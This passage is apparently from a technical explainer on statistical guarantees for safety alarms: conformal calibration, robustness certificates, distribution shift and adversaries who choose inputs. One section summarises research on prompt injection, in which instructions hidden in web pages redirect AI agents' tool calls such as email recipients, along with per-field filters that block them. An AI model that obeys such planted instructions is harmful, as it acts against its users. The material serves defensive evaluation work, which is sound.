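To solve this, the builder replaces each danger score with m, its lowest value over the perturbation set. The builder computes m for each of n unsafe calibration cases and sets the threshold at the kth lowest. An allowed change can then cause a miss on a new unsafe case only if that case's m is below the threshold. The values of m are exchangeable if the unaltered cases are, so the probability that a change can cause a miss is at most k/(n + 1). With 19 unsafe cases and the threshold at the lowest m, the robust miss rate is at most 5% on average over calibration sets.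 With 59 cases and the same threshold rule, it is at most 5% with 95% confidence, by the same binomial calculation as for ordinary misses.

For most networks, nobody can compute m exactly, but a certified lower bound on the score also works. According to *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025), robust conformal methods in general depend on tight estimates of such bounds. In a network with Lipschitz constant K, a change of size r lowers the score by at most Kr, so the builder can lower the ordinary threshold by Kr.

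Guarding against perturbations causes more false alarms. Among the eight cases in the first section, a threshold of 0.34 catches all four unsafe cases and flags two of the four safe ones. If the allowed changes can lower any score by 0.2, the threshold has to drop to 0.14, which flags three of the safe cases. The fourth scores 0.05, but if the changes can also raise scores by 0.2, an altered copy of it can reach 0.25 and be flagged too.

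Much of this research concerns classifiers with many labels, which return a set of labels that should contain the true one. Researchers compare methods by the size of these sets. An alarm would flag any case whose set includes "unsafe", so larger sets would bring more false alarms. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) notes that an early method, published in 2022, adjusted its thresholds in proportion to the radius and often gave overly large sets. Two methods from 2024 made the sets significantly smaller while keeping the guarantee, according to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025). One transforms the scores after training, and the other accounts for the sets during training.

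### One noisy copy per case

Smoothing methods usually need many noisy copies of every input. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one because its guarantee is weaker. Earlier methods ensured that if the prediction set for an original input contains the true label, so does the set for every altered copy. The new method ensures this only on average over inputs and noise.

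An alarm built this way would add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every case before scoring it, both in calibration and in use. By the smoothing formula, a change of length r can raise the probability of a miss from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). To keep the miss rate within α under every such change, the builder calibrates on noisy cases with the stricter target

α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

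The opponent must not know the noise in advance, so the alarm has to draw it afresh for each input.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses the same correction to replace smoothing certificates, which took 2,000 runs of the network per image in its main tests. Its method, ProxC, computes the full certificate only for a calibration set of 200 to 500 unlabelled images. It then approves a new image if the network is confident enough about a single noisy copy. An approval can be false only if the original image has no certificate. ProxC therefore counts how often this quick check approves uncertified calibration images, and raises the required confidence until this is rare enough. On average, at most 5% of future images will then have their label changed by an attack and still get approval.

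The table shows the stricter target for α = 5% and σ = 0.5, the minimum number of unsafe cases an alarm needs to meet it, and Zargarbashi and colleagues' results with a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet.

| Radius r | Stricter target α′ | Fewest unsafe cases | Images certified by smoothing | Images approved by ProxC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 19 | 78.8% | 72.9% |
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 36 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
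| 0.25 | 1.6% | 62 | 64.9% | 46.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.41% | 244 | 54.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | 1,203 | 45.5% | none |

ProxC can't approve any images at a radius of 0.75 because even 500 calibration images are too few for a target of 0.08%. Drawing thousands of noisy copies of each calibration image avoids this problem. With a larger network and 20,000 copies per image, Zargarbashi and colleagues could approve 38.9% of images at that radius.

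At a radius of 0.14, ProxC needed 51 runs per image instead of 2,000, and used 50 of them to choose the label. It approved and correctly classified 48.5% of images, compared with 56.1% for full smoothing. False approvals were 2.3%, within the 5% limit. LipNeXt, the large Lipschitz network described earlier, has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at this radius with a single run, but its guarantee holds for each image separately, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

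If an alarm performed as ProxC did here and flagged everything it could not approve, it would flag at least 44% of all images, compared with 30% for full smoothing. Sending the rejected images to the full certificate instead raised approvals to 72.4%, but it also raised the average number of runs to 829.

The loss was larger for text. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a news-topic classifier against an opponent who inserts tokens, which are words or parts of words. With one insertion, certified accuracy was 84.7% for the full certificate and 66.3% for ProxC. With three insertions, it was 60.3% for the full certificate and 23.5% for ProxC.

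The 5% limit is also a share of all inputs, so if only 2% of inputs are unsafe, an attack could get every one of them labeled "safe" without violating the guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the risk can exceed 5% in rare classes. The builder of an alarm should therefore calibrate on unsafe cases alone, as with ordinary conformal thresholds.

### Calibrating on random changes

Calibrating on randomly altered cases takes less computation than finding the lowest score for each case. Li (2026) tried this in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* with language models that sort network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic and different kinds of attack. Li randomly altered the traffic features that an intruder controls, including packet counts and durations, and checked how often the returned set of labels contained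 the true one. The target was 95%.

On one public dataset, thresholds from unaltered traffic achieved only 39% coverage. Calibrating on traffic with the same kind of random changes restored 95%, but the sets then contained an average of 4.2 of the five labels, or 4.5 when the changes were twice as large. An alarm based on such sets would flag almost everything. The sets were large because the classifier ranked the true label first for only 32% of the altered traffic. On another dataset it did so for 92%, and most sets contained only one label.

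The overall rate also hid failures on rare attacks. The sets contained the true label for close to 95% of all traffic, but for as few as 48% of cases in one rare class. Using a separate threshold for each class raised the lowest rate for any class on that dataset to 98%, but made the sets larger.

This guarantee covers only random changes of the kind used in calibration. To protect against an intruder who chooses the changes, Li removes every feature the intruder can affect, including those calculated from other features, such as a rate (a count divided by a duration). The lowest score over the perturbation set then equals the ordinary score, so the threshold can stay the same. None of 180 attacks on the reduced data changed the classifier's input. But the classifier had less information, and its accuracy fell by 7 to 14 percentage points.

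### Tolerating a fraction ρ of changes

Probabilistic robustness sets a requirement for each input but allows some changes to the input to alter the classifier's output. Engineers choose a distribution for the changes, for example one that shifts each pixel's value by an independent random amount of up to r. The classifier is robust at an input if a change drawn from this distribution alters its output with probability at most ρ.

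Bounding the share of unsafe cases that are missed under more than a fraction ρ of random changes gives more detail than bounding the average miss rate. A classifier that misses 1% of randomly altered unsafe cases might miss one case in a hundred under every change, or miss every case under 1% of changes. If the share is at most q, the average miss rate under random changes is at most q + ρ.

PROVEN, the method of Weng and colleagues, calculates such a guarantee from CROWN's linear lower bound on the score. Suppose the bound has weights w and, for the unaltered input, lies a margin m above the threshold. If the inputs change independently and symmetrically by at most r, Hoeffding's inequality gives

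Pr(miss) ≤ exp(−m² / (2r² Σw²))

In the earlier example of a linear score with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, an unsafe image scored 0.1 above the threshold. The formula gives a probability of a miss below 10^-114 for random changes of up to two brightness steps. A worst-case certificate for this image holds up to 0.8 brightness steps, while a guarantee covering 99.99% of random changes holds up to 10.7, about 13 times as far.

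Neural networks gain much less, probably because the linear bound must hold over the whole range of changes and loosens as that range widens. Weng and colleagues compared the radius covered by 99.99% guarantees with CROWN's worst-case radius, averaged over ten images per network.

| Network | CROWN radius | PROVEN radius at 99.99% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 76.1% |
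| Handwritten digits, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 neurons | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 10.6% |

The gain requires almost no extra computation. Tolerating more exceptions increases the radius only slightly. For the first network, lowering the guarantee from 99.99% to 5% increased it from 0.0556 to 0.0582.

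Independence between pixels is a strong assumption, since a shadow or a dirty lens alters neighbouring pixels together. Weng and colleagues also treat Gaussian noise, which can be correlated. But Gaussian noise is unbounded, and CROWN's bound holds only within a fixed range, so Weng and colleagues make the noise small enough for 99.7% of it to stay in that range. If this figure applies to each pixel separately and the noise is independent, at least one of the 784 pixels in a digit image will leave the range in 88% of draws. The bound isn't proven for those draws, so the Gaussian results are closer to estimates than to certificates.

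### Pairs of real inputs

PROVEN adds noise to one chosen input. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, want a single statement about all the inputs a network will meet, without requiring robustness everywhere. They draw two inputs x and x′ from the operating distribution and require

Pr(|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ K|x′ − x|, given |x′ − x| ≤ r) ≥ 1 − ρ

When two real inputs are close together, their scores should nearly always be close too. Pairs that rarely occur can violate this condition with little effect on the probability.

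To check this, Mangal and colleagues propose joining two copies of the network so that the combined network takes a pair of inputs. A program then works backwards from the outputs to find regions that contain every possible violation, along with some harmless pairs. Sampling inside those regions estimates the probability of a violation. This saves effort because the program has already ruled out violations everywhere else.

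They published the proposal without experiments. It would be hard to apply to images because it requires a known input distribution, and because two photographs drawn at random will almost never be within a few brightness steps of each other. They suggest substituting a standard distribution if necessary. Like a certificate, the condition doesn't test whether the score is right.

### Estimating rare failures

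Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate the fraction of random inputs, or random changes to an input, that violate a safety property, using only the network's outputs. Plain sampling is slow when violations are rare, so they work towards violations in rounds. They draw 10,000 samples, keep the tenth that come closest to a violation, and move copies of these at random without letting them fall below the level already reached. Each repetition brings the samples closer to a violation. If six rounds each keep a tenth and all the final samples are violations, the estimated probability is one in a million.

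The first test of the splitting method used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 of the network's properties, and 172 of them had counterexamples. The splitting method found a counterexample for each of the 172. Plain sampling missed the eight rarest, even with 10 billion samples per property. It also took about three minutes per run, while splitting typically took three seconds.

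The method also ran on an image classifier with about two million parameters. It can show effects that a yes-or-no certificate does not. Webb and colleagues tracked violations in a digit classifier as it was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Violations also became rarer for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 they became more common again after about 20 rounds of training.

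A violation found this way is a definite counterexample. If the method finds none, it gives only a statistical estimate that violations are rarer than a chosen limit. The final samples descend from a small number of early ones, so they aren't independent and the Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply.

### Robustness without much loss of accuracy

Certified training greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue that most of this loss comes from protecting against a tiny fraction of changes to the input. They prove this for a linear classifier separating two round Gaussian classes in d dimensions, with changes drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r. If the classifier is allowed to fail on a fixed fraction ρ > 0 of changes, the gap between the best probabilistically robust error and the best ordinary error shrinks in proportion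 to 1/√d, but when ρ is zero the gap doesn't vanish.

In many dimensions, a random change is nearly parallel to the decision boundary and hardly moves the input towards it. With 3,072 dimensions, an input only 0.04r from the boundary keeps its label under 99% of random changes of length r. This makes the requirement easy to meet, but an opponent needs a change only 4% as long as the ones the classifier appears to withstand.

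Their second theorem shows that for any ρ₀ between 0 and one half, there is a family of classifiers for which worst-case learning requires a number of training examples proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀). For the same family, probabilistically robust learning with a tolerance of at least ρ₀ requires only a constant number, as does ordinary learning. The theorem proves only that such families exist, and neural networks may not be among them. The difference also grows slowly as ρ₀ shrinks, since log₂(1/ρ₀) is about 7 for ρ₀ = 1% and 20 for one in a million.

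For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Robey and colleagues' training method draws random changes to each image and minimises the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of them. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, they compared it with ordinary training and with several kinds of adversarial training, which trains on attacked images. The comparison included DALE, the adversarial method that was most robust to attack.

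| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under at least 99% of random changes | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.8% | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| Robey and colleagues | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The method lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one point and performs best under random changes. Under attack, it performs slightly worse than ordinary training.

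### Who chooses the changes

Critics of probabilistic robustness can point to that last column. The guarantee leaves out a fraction ρ of random changes, and an opponent looks for those changes. However small ρ is, a search guided by the network's own calculations may find one quickly. An opponent who only guesses will also succeed eventually. If ρ is 1% and each attempt is an independent random change, 69 attempts give an even chance of success. Li saw a similar failure in intrusion detection. The prediction sets had been calibrated on random changes, and an attacker who could query the classifier's scores reduced how often the sets contained the true label, by as much as 19 percentage points below the 95% target.

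Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may be unsuitable against an effective adversary, because the counterexamples may occupy a region too small for sampling to find. But they argue that in many applications no adversary chooses the disturbance. Their example is a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly make some mistakes and is probably too large to verify, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. Mangal and colleagues likewise limit their definition to settings without an adversary, and Weng and colleagues mention rounding, preprocessing and background noise as sources of random change.

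This is a good reply for electronic noise in a camera, which engineers can record and compare with the distribution they assumed. It is weaker for rain or dirt on the lens. Nobody chooses those either, but they don't change each pixel's value independently by a uniform random amount. A 99.99% guarantee under uniform noise therefore doesn't limit how often the alarm fails in the rain.

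## Do the test cases represent the cases met in use?

Every bound on the miss rate given so far assumes that the unsafe cases used for testing or calibration resemble those that will occur in use. *KMM-CP* (2026), a paper on conformal prediction, describes this assumption as rarely realistic. The damage from a mismatch depends on what has changed.

### What can change

The simplest change is that unsafe cases become more or less common. This doesn't change the miss rate, which is the share of unsafe cases that the classifier fails to flag. Suppose a phishing filter misses 1% of phishing emails and flags 1% of harmless ones. If phishing falls from one email in 50 to one in 500, the filter still misses 1% of phishing emails. But false alarms rise from a third of all flags to about five-sixths, and users may stop paying attention to the flags.

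The mix of unsafe cases can also change. If an alarm misses more dangerous moments in rain than in dry weather, its overall miss rate rises when a manufacturer sells it in a wetter country, even though its miss rate in each kind of weather stays the same. Unsafe cases may also occur in conditions that the calibration set did not contain, such as snow. An opponent can cause either change on purpose.

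Finally, an input that was safe in testing can be unsafe in use, and the classifier still gives it a low danger score. For example, a ten-metre gap to the car in front may be safe on a dry road but unsafe on ice that the camera can't see.

### Two bounds on the damage

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. "The alarm misses this case" is an event. So if d is the distance between the old and new distributions of unsafe cases,

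new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + d

The second bound uses ratios. The miss rate is a sum over kinds of unsafe case, in which each term is the share of that kind times the miss rate within it. If no kind becomes more than Γ times as frequent, no term grows by more than a factor of Γ, and so

new miss rate ≤ Γ × old miss rate

With Γ = 10, a miss rate of 1% in testing becomes at most 10% in use. The kinds of case have to be narrow enough that the miss rate within each one is the same in use as in testing. If the rain in the new country is heavier as well as more frequent, "rain" is too broad a kind.

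An alarm that misses 2% of dangerous moments in dry weather and 12% in rain misses 5% overall if 30% of dangerous moments happen in rain. The table compares the bounds for four changes. The last change uses the proportions from an example in Pournaderi (2026), *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, where a group grows from 0.05% to about 1% of the population.

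| Change among unsafe cases | New miss rate | Bound from d | Bound from Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain rises from 30% to 50% | 7% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Rain rises from 30% to 90% | 11% | 65% | 15% |
| Snow, new and always missed, makes up 3% | 7.85% | 8% | none |
| A rare kind, always missed in use, becomes 21 times as frequent | 5.95% | 6% | none below 100% |

The ratio bound works well when the shares of familiar kinds of case change moderately. The distance bound works well when a small part of the mix changes drastically, because it allows for the alarm missing every new case. For small miss rates, however, the distance bound is useful only if the distance is very small. With a target of 1%, a distance of only 0.05 could multiply the miss rate by six.

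Comparing danger scores instead of whole inputs can often tighten the first bound. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, point out that two sets of images may differ in many ways that the model ignores, so the distance between their scores can be much smaller than the distance between the images. For an alarm with a threshold, only the share of scores below the threshold matters, so *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores. It includes an example where the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound can support a 90% guarantee but the total variation bound can't at any setting.

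A builder still has to estimate the distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) says that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without knowing the two probability densities. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is easy to estimate from the scores of unsafe cases met in use, but a builder who has those cases can count the misses directly. The bounds are therefore more useful for deciding how much margin to leave than for proving the miss rate in use.

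### Reweighting the old cases

If a builder knows how the mix has changed, weighted conformal prediction can correct for it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight w equal to its frequency in use divided by its frequency in calibration. In the first row of the table, a rainy case gets a weight of 50/30, or 1.67, and a dry one 50/70, or 0.71. The alarm then uses the highest threshold at which

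(total weight of missed calibration cases + weight of the new case) / (total weight of all of them) ≤ α

This is the ordinary conformal rule when the weights are equal, but otherwise the threshold depends on the new case. In the earlier example, a case from the rare group has a weight of 21. The weights of 300 unsafe calibration cases add up to about 300, so the new case alone accounts for 21/321, or about 6.5%, of the total weight. This exceeds a 5% target, so the alarm flags every case from the group whatever its score.

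The builder can estimate the weights without any labels from use by training a second classifier to tell inputs in the calibration data from inputs met in use. If it gives an input a 75% chance of coming from use, the odds are 3 to 1 and the weight is 3. These weights are also right for the unsafe cases alone, up to a constant that cancels, if the chance of danger given the input is the same in use as in the calibration data. This condition does not hold in the ice example.

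Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, using prediction intervals designed to miss the true value 10% of the time. Averaged over 5,000 random splits with shifted test data, the intervals missed it 17.8% of the time without weights, 9.2% with the true weights and 9.0% with estimated weights. This is good evidence for the method, but each measurement had only five input variables. A camera image has thousands, which makes the ratio of densities used for the weights much harder to estimate. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest basing the weights on a simpler variable that drives the change, if there is one. For a driver warning, that might be the weather, as long as rainy scenes look the same in both places.

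Weighting also reduces the effective number of cases, commonly estimated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 100 unsafe cases, 30 of them in rain, the weights above leave an effective 84. More extreme weights require far more data, especially for a high-confidence guarantee. With a 5% target at 95% confidence and weights of up to 4, Pournaderi's guarantee needs about 1,100 calibration cases to be useful, or 9,600 if the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. Without any shift, 59 are enough.

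The largest weight can overstate the loss of data. Pournaderi proves that this loss depends mainly on the average weight among the highest-weighted share α of the cases in use. In the rare-group example, the largest weight is 21, but that average is only 5.2 because the weight of 21 applies to just 1% of cases. An earlier method by Park and colleagues keeps each calibration case with a probability proportional to its weight, so that the remaining sample matches the cases in use. In this example, it would keep only about 5% of the calibration cases, so obtaining 59 would require over 1,200.

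Weighting cannot make up for a kind of case that is missing from the calibration set. For example, if the set has no cases with snow, there are none to give more weight.

### Leaving a margin

A builder who can't estimate weights can choose a threshold that works for every mix within some range. If no kind of case becomes more than Γ times as frequent in use, setting the threshold for a miss rate of α/Γ keeps the miss rate in use within α, and the builder doesn't have to know which kinds will become more frequent. Pournaderi also traces this rule to Park and colleagues. With a 1% target and Γ = 10, the threshold has to meet 0.1%, which takes at least 999 unsafe cases for an average guarantee and 2,995 for 95% confidence. If the limit is instead a total variation distance of d, the threshold has to meet α − d, which is impossible when d is larger than α.

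The usual result is a miss rate far below the target and more false alarms than necessary. Choosing Γ also takes judgement because, as Pournaderi warns, the largest ratio found in a sample may not be the largest possible. The makeup of the calibration set sometimes gives a limit. If each known kind of case makes up at least 10% of the set, Γ can't exceed 10 as long as no new kinds appear, because no kind can make up more than 100% of the cases met in use. A builder can lower Γ by deliberately collecting more of the rare kinds.

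If conditions drift gradually, recent cases are a better guide than old ones. Barber and colleagues fix the weights in advance, for example so that each case counts 1% less than the one after it. The miss rate can then exceed its target by at most a weighted average, over the old cases, of how far swapping each one with the new case shifts the distribution of the data, measured in total variation. Suppose the cases are independent and their distribution drifts by 0.0001 in total variation from one to the next. The bound allows an excess of 50 percentage points if 5,000 cases are weighted equally, but only two with the declining weights. However, the declining weights never add up to more than 99 times the weight of the new case, so the alarm can't meet a target below 1% however long the record is. Unlike estimated ratios, fixed weights don't weaken the guarantee if nothing has drifted.

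### Adjusting the threshold in use

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, doesn't need to know anything about the change. It keeps a working target a and updates it after every unsafe case:

new a = a + η(α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the alarm missed the case and 0 if it caught it, and η is a step size. With α at 5% and η at 0.01, a miss lowers the working target by 0.95 of a percentage point and a catch raises it by 0.05. Nineteen catches therefore reverse the effect of one miss on the target, which keeps the long-run miss rate near one in 20 whatever the order or mix of cases.

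The guarantee is loose until many unsafe cases have occurred. After T unsafe cases, the average miss rate is within roughly 1/(ηT) of the target, where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.01, the gap is at most about ten percentage points after 1,000 unsafe cases and one point after 10,000. Larger steps narrow the gap faster but make the threshold fluctuate more. If the danger is rare, the alarm could be out of date before the average settles.

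The method also depends on its misses being reported. Suppose a fleet operator learns of every danger the alarm caught but only half of those it missed. The rule settles where reported misses make up 5% of reported dangers, so the true miss rate is about 9.5%.

Other monitors only warn that an earlier guarantee may no longer hold. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks a function measuring how close a robot is to danger. The function is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value should never rise as the robot moves. If that condition holds, a robot that starts where the function equals 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever becoming unsafe. But the function is learned from data, and the condition may fail in a new environment.

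The monitor bets against the condition, starting with a stake of 1. At every step it multiplies the stake by 1 + λδ, where δ is the latest rise in the function and λ is the size of the bet, chosen so that the stake can never become negative. If the condition holds, the stake is not expected to grow under any betting strategy, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An engineer who treats a stake of 20 as a warning can therefore check after every step and stop at any time, with at most a 5% chance of a false warning in that run. If the function rises by 0.02 at every step and λ is 10, the stake grows by 20% a step and passes 20 after 17 steps.

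Ordinary tests can't check repeatedly, as new cases arrive, whether the test cases still represent those met in use, because the tester has to fix the number of cases in advance. Cao and colleagues say that monitors based on adaptive conformal inference give guarantees that hold only on average or in the long run. But their own guarantee covers false warnings, not missed ones, and their monitor may take too long to detect that the test cases are no longer representative. A warning means that the safety argument is no longer supported, not that the robot is about to crash.

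### No guarantee for every input

Even when the test cases match use perfectly, an alarm can fail badly on one kind of danger, because the overall miss rate is an average. Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each individual input, but Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues explain that if a method predicts intervals and its guarantee holds for every distribution and almost every input, the intervals must have infinite expected length wherever the exact input has zero probability of occurring.

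The same reasoning applies to alarms. A builder might promise that an alarm will miss any given unsafe input at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution. But a photograph that the alarm usually lets pass could be unsafe, along with a few nearly identical ones, and such photographs could be too rare to appear in the calibration set. The calibration data would then look the same as before, so the alarm would still usually let the photograph pass. To keep the promise in every such situation, the alarm has to flag every input at least 95% of the time, including the safe ones, which makes it no better than flagging at random.

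A builder can assume that similar inputs carry similar risks, or can give a weaker guarantee. The usual compromise is a separate guarantee for each of several groups, such as rain, fog and dry weather. The builder sets each group's threshold from that group's unsafe cases. The usual ranking argument then holds within each group, as *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows.

Separate thresholds also protect against changes in the mix of groups. If the alarm misses at most 5% of unsafe cases in every group, it misses at most 5% overall, whatever each group's share. But each group needs enough unsafe cases of its own, and a 5% average guarantee takes 19 per group. With ten groups, guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% in every group with 95% confidence overall takes 104 per group, or 1,040 in total, compared with 59 for a single threshold.

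### Rare fields in tool calls

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an average can hide. It studies AI agents, which are language models that act by issuing structured commands, or tool calls. A command to send an email has separate fields for the recipient, the text and the attachments. If someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, the agent may send the email to the wrong person. A filter checks each field and blocks it if it seems to come from the untrusted page or document rather than the user's request. A violation is a field that the hidden instructions changed against the user's wishes and that the filter did not block.

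If a type of field makes up a share p of all fields, an overall limit of α on the violation rate guarantees only a limit of α/p for that type. This is the ratio bound again, since a type with share p can become at most 1/p times as frequent. In their data, fields that specify where an action is directed, such as recipients and payment accounts, made up about 12% of the total. An overall limit of 1% therefore allows violations in about 8% of these fields if the others have none.

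On one benchmark, a filter with an overall violation limit of 10% let through every attacked recipient or account field, yet its overall violation rate was only 2.9% because harmless fields lowered the average. On a second benchmark, with separate thresholds and a 1% limit, violation rates in recipient and account fields were between 0% and 0.3% for six language models.

Credentials, such as passwords, were too rare to support a separate 1% limit on violations. Showing that limit with 95% confidence takes about 300 credential fields without a violation, and the six models together produced only about 91. Rahman and colleagues saw no violations in those, which supports a limit of about 3%. They pooled credentials with commands and recipients instead, but the guarantee for the pool doesn't carry over to credentials. If credentials made up a tenth of the pool, a 1% limit for the whole pool would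 allow violations in 10% of them.

Their violation rate counts all fields of a type, attacked or not, so it isn't a miss rate. It falls when attacks become rarer, even if the filter stops the same share of them. They show that calibrating on attacked fields alone removes this dependence on how common attacks are. In their tests the difference was small because attackers had targeted 85% to 94% of the recipient and account fields.

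Separate thresholds also worked better when conditions changed. Rahman and colleagues set a limit of 2% and applied the filters, without recalibrating them, to eight combinations of new models and new attacks. Filters with separate thresholds stayed within the limit every time, while a conformal filter with a single threshold did so 57.5% of the time. When they added increasing noise to the scores in another test, the separate threshold exceeded 2% only once the total variation distance reached about 0.41. At that distance, the distance bound would have allowed 43%.

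Separate thresholds reduced task completion from 35% for undefended agents to 10% if a blocked field ended the task, or 25% if the filter could restore a trusted value. These figures come from recorded runs of older models such as GPT-4o. Nobody reran the agents after a block, so an agent that can find another way to finish its task might do better.

### Photographs and sketches

Group thresholds can fail too, if the groups themselves change. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested three families of vision-language models, which label an image by comparing it with short texts. They used photographs from 1,000 classes to calibrate sets of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time, then showed the models sketches of the same classes.

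The sets still contained the right label for about 86% of sketches overall, but they never did in the worst class, and in 10% to 12% of classes they did less than 70% of the time. With 50 sketches per class, chance alone would put almost no class below 70%. If the classes were kinds of danger, an alarm with an acceptable average would miss some kinds completely.

Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the worst class from about 20% to between 52% and 55% on new photographs, but made almost no difference to the share of classes that failed on sketches. The thresholds that classes needed for sketches correlated only weakly (0.09 to 0.20) with those that suited photographs. Sharma and Dutta also tried to predict from the photographs which classes would fail, but none of their measures, such as accuracy or confidence, had a correlation above 0.19 with the results on sketches. Accuracy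 on the sketches themselves had a correlation of about 0.7, but measuring it requires labelled sketches.

Leaving a larger margin didn't solve the problem. Raising the target for one model from 90% to 99.9% increased the average set to 453 of the 1,000 labels, but the sets still included the right label for only 31% of the worst class. With a method that adapts to unlabelled sketches, the sets again included the right label about 90% of the time on average, but for none of the worst class. Larger models were more accurate, but the share of failing classes hardly changed.

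Only labelled sketches made a large difference. When the thresholds were set from them, the worst class reached 75%. With 15 per class (15,000 in all), it reached about 53%. With five or fewer per class, the rule had to include every label, because a 10% target requires at least nine cases per group.

Sharma and Dutta tested object recognition, not harm detection, and the change from photographs to sketches is bigger than most alarms will meet. An alarm also has to separate only two classes, not a thousand. Even so, their results are a strong reason not to assume that a good average, or group thresholds that worked on old data, will carry over to new conditions.

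### Data from use

A sample of unsafe cases from use, chosen without regard to whether the alarm flagged them, would settle the question for a particular alarm. If the alarm flags all 299 cases in a sample of 299, its miss rate in use is at most 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the calibration data looked like. Each group that matters needs its own sample.

Such samples are hard to get because missed cases go unnoticed. Suppose a filter screens a million messages, 2% of them are unsafe and it misses 1% of those. Its 200 misses are among some 980,000 messages that passed, so a random check of 10,000 of these would find about two. Auditors can check messages just below the threshold more often and weight the results accordingly. They know the weights exactly because they chose the sampling rates. But if they check only one in 1,000 of the lowest-scoring messages, each miss they find there counts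 as 1,000 misses, so the estimate may be very imprecise.

If a car warns its driver and the driver brakes, nobody learns whether the gap to the vehicle ahead would have become too short. The manufacturer can avoid this by first running the system silently in the new country, where drivers don't have the warning yet and so lose no protection. The recordings then show which moments became dangerous and whether the system would have flagged them.

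Before a classifier has been used, its builder can hold out whole cities, seasons or types of attack from the old data and treat them as new. Splitting the data at random makes the test too easy. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured the extra harm from choosing the safest of several chatbots using old requests instead of the test requests themselves. The extra harm was 0.3 to 3 percentage points with random splits, but 4.5 to 11.3 when whole categories of request were held out. This kind of test shows how the classifier handles the changes its builder thought of.

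After launch, the betting method can test the miss rate directly. With a 5% target and λ = 3, each missed unsafe case multiplies the stake by 3.85 and each caught unsafe case multiplies it by 0.85. If the true miss rate has risen to 20%, the stake will typically pass 20 within a few dozen unsafe cases, and the operator can check it after every case. The test still requires correct labels and a sample that includes the missed cases.

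How often to repeat all this depends on how fast conditions change. He and colleagues expect engineers to need new data for their simulator only occasionally. That may be reasonable for an aircraft, whose handling changes little from year to year, but it is much less reasonable for a phishing filter, because senders change their emails as soon as too few get through.

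## What happens when an opponent chooses the inputs?

A sender can rewrite a phishing email until the filter misses it. A miss rate describes unsafe cases drawn at random from a distribution, so it may be a poor guide to how often the filter misses emails chosen this way.

### Picking a case instead of drawing one

When a conformal alarm's threshold is the lowest danger score among 19 calibration cases, the alarm misses a new unsafe case only if that case scores lowest of the 20. The chance of this is 5% if the 20 cases are exchangeable. An opponent who searches for an unsafe case below the threshold and submits it causes a miss every time. The cases are no longer exchangeable because the opponent chose the new one for its low score. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) notes that exchangeability "fails by design"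 if someone chooses the test queries after seeing the calibration set.

An opponent with less knowledge can still cause frequent misses. Suppose an opponent collects 19 ordinary unsafe cases, can tell which one has the lowest danger score, and submits it. The alarm misses that case if its score is lower than those of all 19 calibration cases. The lowest of the 38 scores is equally likely to be in either group, so the chance of a miss is 50%.

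For the same reason, the Clopper–Pearson bound does not apply to a case the opponent chooses. It still holds for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases.

### Repeated attempts

An unskilled opponent can keep trying. If each attempt is an independent draw and the miss rate is p, at least one of m attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m.

| Miss rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
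|---|---|---|---|
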